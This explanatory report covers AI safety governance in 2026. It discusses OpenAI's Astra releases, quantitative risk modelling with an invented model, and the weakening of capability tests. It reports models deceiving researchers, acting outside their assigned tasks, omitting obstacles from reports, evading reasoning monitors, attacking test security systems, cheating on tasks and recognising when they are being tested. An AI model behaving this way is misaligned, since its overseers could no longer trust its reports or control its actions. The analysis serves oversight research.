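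On 3 September, two days after classifying Astra as Critical, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which allows the company to release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient, as it did here. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later.

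Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restriction would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to repair their own security weaknesses. OpenAI warned ordinary users that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI published some measurements of the safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems while they were supposed to be working on a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in public products, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

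These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't say what scores would have been good enough. The refusal rate is a key control indicator, and under the scheme Campos and colleagues propose, OpenAI would have set a minimum for it before testing. Other filters might catch most of the remaining 8.5%, or a determined attacker might keep trying until one request succeeded, and the published scores don't show which is more likely.

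The outside evidence for the Critical rating itself is better. In December, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had asked the models to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12.

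A mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it didn't give them any login details. The simulation also had no security team trying to stop them. The results therefore support OpenAI's view that Astra is much more capable than earlier models, but we can't infer from them how often Astra would succeed if it attacked a defended network from outside.

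OpenAI's announcement also bears on Anthropic's argument that burdensome requirements discourage companies from declaring that a model has reached the threshold that triggers them. OpenAI still made the declaration, but it had already accepted most of the delay and built the safeguards, so the announcement added relatively little burden. The incentive not to declare would be stronger if naming a model Critical meant that the company couldn't sell it.

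### The model OpenAI held back

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

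This is some of the best evidence that an internal process can stop a release. The tests revealed the problem before customers had the model, and OpenAI gave up what it had expected to be a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help, even though it was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. But an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that was dangerous for some other reason.

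GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI has released publicly at the High level for AI self-improvement. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also had to adjust the model's refusals after finding that it had become easier to trick.

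The omissions resemble one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may well be much better than the cancelled model, but the quoted system card comparisons are with the original GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't see which requirement GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed. thezvi gives OpenAI credit for reporting the problems plainly, but doubts that its extra precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

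### What the pauses can and can't make up for

The incidents are evidence of weak controls at companies that assessors rank among the best. OpenAI's test isolation failed in July and again in September. Anthropic ran tests against the wrong targets and did not tell the public for months. Preventing these failures did not require new science, since other industries already know how to isolate dangerous tests from the outside world and check the isolation before they start.

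The pauses are evidence about whether managers will act once they know that a control has failed. OpenAI's managers did so several times, and InfoCom reports the company's claim that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards. Few of the frameworks would have led an outsider to expect this. But a company can respond to a danger only after noticing it, and for nine days in July the attack gave OpenAI no reason to pause because the company hadn't yet traced it to its own agents.

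That is why the faster detection in September is more encouraging than the length of any pause. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company took minutes to recognise a failure that had taken days to recognise in July, and it stopped its most important training as a result. METR and Redwood's findings are a reason for caution, because agents might have been able to hide some actions from the monitors.

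The companies also chose for themselves when to stop, how long to wait and what would count as fixed. OpenAI's rule for Critical models accounts for some of the delay to Astra, but most of the other stops followed an escape or a disappointing test. A company that makes these decisions case by case can be more cautious than its written policy, as OpenAI was in September, or less cautious when commercial pressure is greater. The pauses of 2026 ended within weeks, after engineers found and repaired faults, so they are much weaker evidence of what a company would do about a danger it didn't know how to fix.

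## How would the risk from an AI model be put into numbers?

Engineers calculate the probability of a rare disaster by splitting it into steps, estimating how likely each step is, and multiplying those probabilities. They then compare the result with a risk tolerance. American nuclear regulators have drawn on this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, since the 1970s. It is difficult to apply to an AI model because hardly anyone has measured the probabilities of the steps.

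*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying three quantities: how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the harm. The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a burglar who has got past the alarm is probably more skilled than most, and so has a better chance of opening the safe. Using the figure for an average burglar would therefore underestimate the risk.

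### How reactors and aircraft get their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for no more than one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this goal would have about one such accident a century. For accidents that also release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can leave, EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives an objective of one per 100,000 years. The aviation limit is stricter still, at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate as one in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

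Accidents are too rare to check figures like these against, so engineers work from the records of parts that fail often enough to count. For example, nuclear plants regularly test their emergency generators, so operators can use many recorded starts to estimate how often a generator fails. Airlines have similar records for engines and other parts, from fleets that fly tens of millions of hours a year.

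A hypothetical plant loses outside power once every 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 20 × 100 × 100 years, or once in 200,000 years. If instead one in ten generator failures has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the other generator, the plant loses all power about once in 20,000 years, ten times as often. Each generator still fails once in 100 tries, so an analyst who looked only at the records for single generators would miss the difference.

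Even with good records, the results of nuclear risk assessments are controversial. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, critics complained that the assessments gave a much lower likelihood of a major accident than a simple count of the world's accidents did, and that none of them had predicted what happened at Fukushima. George Apostolakis, then one of the regulator's commissioners, was concerned that the count was oversimplified and that critics had misunderstood what such models are for. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the calculations unrealistic and overly optimistic because they covered damage to the core but ignored the used fuel that plants store in pools.

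Missing scenarios have been a known problem since the method began. In the summary of its pioneering Reactor Safety Study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission discussed how anyone could know that the study had included all accidents. Siu and colleagues explain that the regulator treats the calculations as one input to its decisions, alongside other technical and non-technical considerations.

An AI company has much less evidence for estimating risk. It may replace its best model before anyone has gathered much data on how that model fails, and a new model has no standard parts whose failure rates are already known from the last one.

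### A calculation for Heron

Heron is an invented model, and all the figures here are made up. The company that built it has to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To check whether Heron meets that tolerance for one kind of cyberattack by criminal groups, the company needs five estimates.

| Factor | What the company has to estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Groups that try this kind of attack in a year | 50 |
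| Access | Share of them that get past the safeguards and obtain Heron's full help | 10% |
| Success | Chance that an attack succeeds without AI | 2% |
| Uplift | How many times likelier success becomes with Heron's help | 3 |
| Scale | Share of successful attacks that do at least $500 million in damage | 2% |

Five of the 50 groups get Heron's help. Each has a 6% chance of success, so together they carry out an average of 0.3 successful attacks a year, and 2% of those do $500 million in damage. This gives about a 0.6% chance per year of an attack that damaging, which is below the tolerance. The same five groups would have caused a third of that risk without Heron, so the model adds about 0.4 percentage points.

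The company can only estimate these figures. Suppose it is 95% confident that each true value lies within a factor of 3 of its best guess, so that the number of attempts, for instance, is between about 17 and 150. To combine the five ranges, we need to assume a probability distribution for each factor. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, under which the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the best guess. This makes the true value as likely to be more than three times the best guess as less than a third of it. The lognormal is imperfect for probabilities because it allows values above 100%, but it works reasonably well when they are small.

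Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the uncertainties add up in a simple way. If the five errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel out. The spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of factors:

√5 × ln 3 ≈ 2.24 × 1.10 ≈ 2.46, and e^2.46 ≈ 12.

The company's estimate of Heron's yearly risk could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of about 12, so the actual risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 7%.

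If the errors are fully shared, the five factors are all too low or all too high, so the errors don't cancel and the estimate could be off by up to a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 in either direction. Heron would contribute to a $500 million attack once in about 40,000 years at the bottom of that range and more than once a year at the top.

The truth probably lies between these cases, because one mistake can affect several factors. If the testers underestimated Heron, they may have set the uplift too low and also missed that a more useful model would attract more groups and let them attack larger targets. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 70.

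The uncertainty also affects whether Heron passes. The 0.6% is the median, so the true risk is as likely to be above it as below. The high values are much further from the median than the low ones, which raises the average. If the errors are independent, the average is about 1.3%, which is over the tolerance, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the true risk is also over the tolerance. A company could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on whether its rule uses the median or the average.

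### What a clean test record can prove

The access factor depends on how well the safeguards work, which testers can try to measure. Even if they make 1,000 separate attempts to get forbidden help from Heron and every attempt fails, the safeguards' true failure rate could still be well above zero.

If the safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test rules out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

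At a failure rate of 0.3%, Heron would answer 3,000 out of a million forbidden requests. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need three million trials without a failure. The older industries couldn't have proved their own targets this way either, because they would have needed 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. So they build their estimates from component records.

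The rule also assumes that the trials are a representative sample of what the safeguard will face. This is reasonable for a generator, since the weather doesn't depend on the generator's weak points. But an attacker looks for a safeguard's weak points and keeps using any they find. A safeguard that stops all 1,000 of the testers' attempts might fail nearly every time against someone who has found a method the testers didn't think of. The 0.3% limit would then apply only to attempts like the testers' own.

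A lack of disasters is even weaker evidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. But the limit is loose if we count only the years in which people have had capable chatbots. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 50%, and the models have changed greatly in that time.

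### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

There is at least some experimental evidence on uplift, from the trial of laboratory novices that Panoplia Laboratories (since renamed Active Site) ran in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

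The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean anything, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

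After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have tripled it. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%.

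The models' frequent wrong answers on the DNA assembly task help to explain why the effect wasn't larger, since novices may not have known enough to notice them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is a factor of about 1.9 either way, compared with the factor of 3 we assumed for Heron. If the other four factors stayed as uncertain as before, narrowing uplift this much would reduce the uncertainty in the product only from a factor of 12 to about 10, and even knowing uplift exactly would leave a factor of 9.

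The figure is also specific to novices using models from mid-2025. The researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials, so the trial didn't cover the work of setting one up. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. A company that used 1.4 for a late-2026 model would be assuming that more than a year of progress had made no difference.

### Asking experts to fill the gaps

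Researchers can't run a trial to find out how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, so they ask experts for estimates through a structured process called expert elicitation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on this method because they lack historical precedents, and notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses it. Nuclear experts, however, can compare their judgements with decades of operating experience.

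The Forecasting Research Institute has used this approach for biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

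The Active Site trial made it possible to check some of this expertise. Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecast for the AI group was a 27% success rate, about five times the real figure of 5.2%. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Superforecasters were the most accurate, with a median of 16%.

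The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the forecasters disagreed widely. Even the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so the median isn't an estimate of the risk from AI models.

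Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the trial's results. Nearly half left their estimate unchanged, but the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the forecasts moved much closer together. The trial's results may explain part of that convergence, but people had also seen one another's forecasts, and closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median outbreak forecast roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. An increase of less than five times makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, and it suggests that uplift in a test may not mean an equal increase in risk.

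GovAI's report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk. It estimates a rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the death estimate depends as much on the assumed size of the epidemic as on anything about AI. The abstract on GovAI's website gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% instead.

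According to that abstract, the estimate assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it produces significant results in a study of operational risk. In the Active Site trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the internet group's. The trial was small and used different tasks, but it gives no sign that models provided the assumed ten-point increase by mid-2025. The 1.0% is therefore a forecast for models more helpful than those in the trial.

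### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI has made a more complete attempt for cybersecurity, where attacks are common enough to give analysts some data to start from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss in dollars.

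They first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks on Cybench or on BountyBench, another public test of hacking ability. A better score leads to new estimates of the factors, and so to a new figure for the expected loss. Most company frameworks lack this link between a key risk indicator and real harm.

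The experts gave a best guess and a range for every factor. To combine them, Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. In each round they took all the values from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing different experts' answers would have let those errors cancel out when they shouldn't.

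This work takes a lot of expert time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, could require each expert to give 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers.

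On the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected AI to increase risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans on probabilities but often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. We don't know which group was closer to the truth. The human answers weren't always careful. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the starting estimate, apparently without taking that estimate into account.

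In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. In the other two it was lower, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the drop was an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the starting estimates had, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

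The team also calculated the risk from a future model that could solve every task on both tests, and it was higher still. Models have nearly reached that level on Cybench. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench's tasks, and Anthropic has since reported 96% for Claude Opus 4.7. Once models solve almost every task, their scores are too close together to show which model is more dangerous. Many capability tests have this problem.

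Murray and colleagues left out the access factor because they thought determined attackers could get around most safeguards. Leaving it out would raise the estimate for Heron from 0.6% to about 6%. They also didn't model how defenders would respond. They describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, although they think comparisons between scenarios can help defenders set priorities.

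### What the EU Code asks for

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to produce some kind of risk estimate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, for each systemic risk a company gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, tests the model, maps out how the harm would come about, estimates the risk, and continues monitoring after release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that estimating a risk under the Code means assessing both its probability and its severity. Most of the published frameworks would not meet this requirement because they give no probability.

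The company then compares the estimate with its own acceptance criteria and decides whether to go ahead. A nuclear engineer follows the same steps, except that an AI company chooses its own limit. Two companies could therefore calculate the same risk and reach opposite decisions while both following the Code.

The Code makes some allowance for uncertainty. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to forecast when a model will pass the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They must state their assumptions, and may give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The chapter cites the precautionary principle for risks where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. Under the chapter, companies should also consider current trends when they identify risks.

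### Rough numbers or false precision?

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that errors are easier to notice in a number than in a verbal description, though they don't claim that the present estimates are accurate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a prediction that AI will increase damage tenfold. If losses stay flat, the forecasters know they were wrong and can look for the mistake. A prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

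People can also use numbers to find where they disagree. A critic who thinks 30% of criminal groups could get past Heron's safeguards, rather than 10%, can put that figure into the table and get a risk of 1.8%, which is over the tolerance. The company and the critic then know they should be arguing about the safeguards. If the company had published only "low risk", they might never have found this out.

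Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that numbers are easier to compare and combine, but warn that they can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision". The danger is greatest when people use them to compare very different risks or divide up a budget. A reader who sees 0.6% for Heron and 0.9% for another model will probably conclude that Heron is safer, although an uncertainty of a factor of 12 either way makes the difference meaningless.

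A long calculation is also easy to bias. A company that wanted a lower figure could halve each of Heron's five inputs. Each change would be well within the range of honest disagreement, but together they would reduce the risk 32-fold, from 0.6% to about 0.02%. A team that hoped to release the model might get the same result without being dishonest, just by choosing the lower plausible figure each time.

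The method works worst for the harms that worry people most. Murray, Quarks and colleagues note that if nobody currently attempts a certain kind of attack, the starting figure is zero. Multiplying zero can't produce an estimate, so the experts have to invent a number of attempts instead of adjusting a known one. Loss of control presents the same difficulty because there is no record of past catastrophes to start from. Heron's 0.6% also covers only one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, so the company would need many more such calculations to estimate the model's total risk.

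I think much of this dispute goes away once we ask what the number is for. If the company wants to know how much a new filter would help, it can compare Heron's risk with and without the filter. The estimates for attempts, success, uplift and scale are the same in both calculations, so they cancel out. Only the access factor matters, and even very rough numbers can be useful. If the company wants to know whether the risk is below 1%, nothing cancels, and the full factor of 12 applies.

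Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place likelihoods in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands better reflect the uncertainty, but a risk that is uncertain by a factor of 12 either way could still fall in any of three neighbouring bands.

Another option is to apply the tolerance to the top of the range. For Heron, the top is 7%, so the company would have to reduce the risk sevenfold before release, for example by improving the safeguards until only about one group in 70 got past them. It could also pay for research that narrowed the range. Under a rule based only on the best guess, the company gains nothing by learning more about a model that already passes, and what it learns might make the model fail.

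## Can tests still measure what the most capable models can do?

Tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are getting worse at showing that it lacks one, which companies have long relied on them to do. In January 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR explained that AI labs implicitly used low scores to justify releasing their models, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Scores were already rising by then. On Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology released in July 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% that September on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored 79%. Buck Shlegeris, who researches evaluations, predicted that within a year companies would no longer be able to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. His prediction was close.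 By June 2025, OpenAI was strengthening its biology safeguards because its models were approaching the company's High threshold.

### What a clean result is worth

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into networks of that kind, but a model that fails may either lack the skill or have been given poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. Failure proves that the model lacks the skill only if the testers have tried every way to bring it out, and they can't be sure that they have. The score of Heron, the invented model, rose from 47% to 64% when the testers worked harder, although its knowledge of hacking hadn't changed.

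Successes need checking too, because a model may have seen the answers in training or found a way to pass without doing the task. In either case, the score may overstate the ability being tested.

A clean test result is more reassuring when the test is more likely to catch the ability in a model that has it. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the test never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability. A test that catches 90% of them would find 180 and miss 20, so 820 models would get a clean result and 20 of those (2.4%) would have the ability. A test that catches only half would miss 100, so 100 of the 900 models with a clean result (11%) would have it.

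This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If p is the chance of danger before the test and s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, then after a clean result

P(dangerous) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

Experts might estimate a 20% chance that a model is dangerous before it is tested. If the test then finds no danger, a company that believes the test catches 90% of dangerous models, when it really catches half, would underestimate the remaining risk more than fourfold. To lower the risk from 20% to below 1%, the test would have to catch about 96%. For a more capable model, experts might start at 50%, and passing a test that catches half would still leave a 33% chance that the model is dangerous.

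A second clean test result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only if the second test can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. If two tests each independently catch half of the dangerous models, 50 of the 200 pass both, and the chance falls to about 6%. If both tests used the same weak tools and so miss the same models, the chance stays at 11%.

The catch rate is hard to measure because testers would need a set of models already known to have the ability, and no such set exists for the newest models. So the flaws in the tests matter mainly because of how they affect the catch rate.

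### When the tasks run out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed for each task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

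To find the crossing point, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

In May, Claude Mythos Preview's measured time horizon reached roughly 16 hours, the edge of the test's range (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, 2026). METR says measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, since only 5 of the 228 were that long (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

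Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 55% on such tasks would solve all five about one time in 20, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A perfect score therefore rules out only success rates below about 55%, with 95% confidence. A model with that score might solve 60% of all 16-hour tasks or nearly all of them, and its time horizon could be 20 hours or 200.

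On a test scored as a percentage, a ceiling can only make a model look less capable than it is. A time horizon near the ceiling is also noisy. METR has to extend the curve past most of its data, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

The 16-hour limit applies to METR's older task set, which METR has since replaced. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than anything in the old one. The update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still warns that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete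 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from a 40-hour week to a 160-hour month in a little over seven months, and a set of tasks that stopped at one month would be nearly useless for measuring the best models by the summer of 2027.

The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lee points out that most AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that measured time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research.

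Naam's objection is strong for automated AI research, where it is often unclear what success would look like. It is weaker, and so less reassuring, for cyberattacks, because an attacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, and developers can train models on tasks with such clear results. A high score on a hacking test may therefore predict success in real attacks better than a high score on a programming test predicts success in running a research project.

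### What counts as a success

METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR doesn't consider the results robust.

No way of scoring a task on which the model cheated is clearly right. If testers count it as a failure, they may underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. If they count it as a success, they credit the model with an ability it didn't show. Leaving the run out avoids both mistakes but shrinks the set of hard tasks, which was already too small. For a risk assessment, a range from 11 to 270 hours reflects the uncertainty better than any single figure, but it is too wide to be much use.

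Automatic scoring can also pass work that isn't good enough. METR asked four experienced developers to review 296 pieces of AI-written code from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source software. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the developers, who maintain the projects, would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed. They also approved only 68% of human solutions that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted its results for this. After the adjustment, the developers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes by automatic scoring and 8 minutes by the developers' judgement.

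The study covered models from 2025 and earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed. The test clearly overstated the models' ability, at least to do useful work. Some of the code was rejected only for poor style, which wouldn't matter to an attacker, but some didn't fix the problem at all, which would matter to anyone using it.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. An AI model takes the test through a harness, which is software that passes it information and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what information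 stays available to the model during a task.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, since the standard harness doesn't favour any of them. The 99.9% is more useful for judging danger, because a determined user can also build better software around a model. A tester who had only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra failed more than a third of the time, when with better software it could succeed almost every time. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but a test that does could underestimate a model in the same way.

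*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 set of recommendations, suggests that companies show that their supporting software is at least as good as a public baseline. It accepts weak elicitation for a model that is far from any threshold, as long as the company is testing properly by the time a model reaches one. This saves a lot of effort, but the company would be relying on the weak test to know how far away the threshold is. A 37-point gap like Astra's would use up a large safety margin.

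Weak supporting software biases scores downward, but some smaller testing choices can move them either way and so mostly add noise. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Results differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Testers can reduce this noise by varying the format and averaging the results, but averaging doesn't correct a flaw that pushes every result in the same direction.

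### Models that recognise a test

Many safety tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it breaks a rule when nobody seems to be watching. These tests rely on the model behaving the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule and hides it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that, across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers think this explains part of the improvement, but they don't know how much.

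Awareness of being tested rose much more, from 2% to 20.6%, during an experimental OpenAI training run meant to improve capabilities. The model wasn't being trained to behave well in safety tests, so the result suggests that models may learn to recognise tests as a by-product of becoming more capable.

Apollo Research points out that if researchers see only the good behaviour and not the reason for it, they may conclude that a model is safe when it behaved well only because it understood what the test was for. However, some models correctly guessed the purpose of a test and misbehaved anyway.

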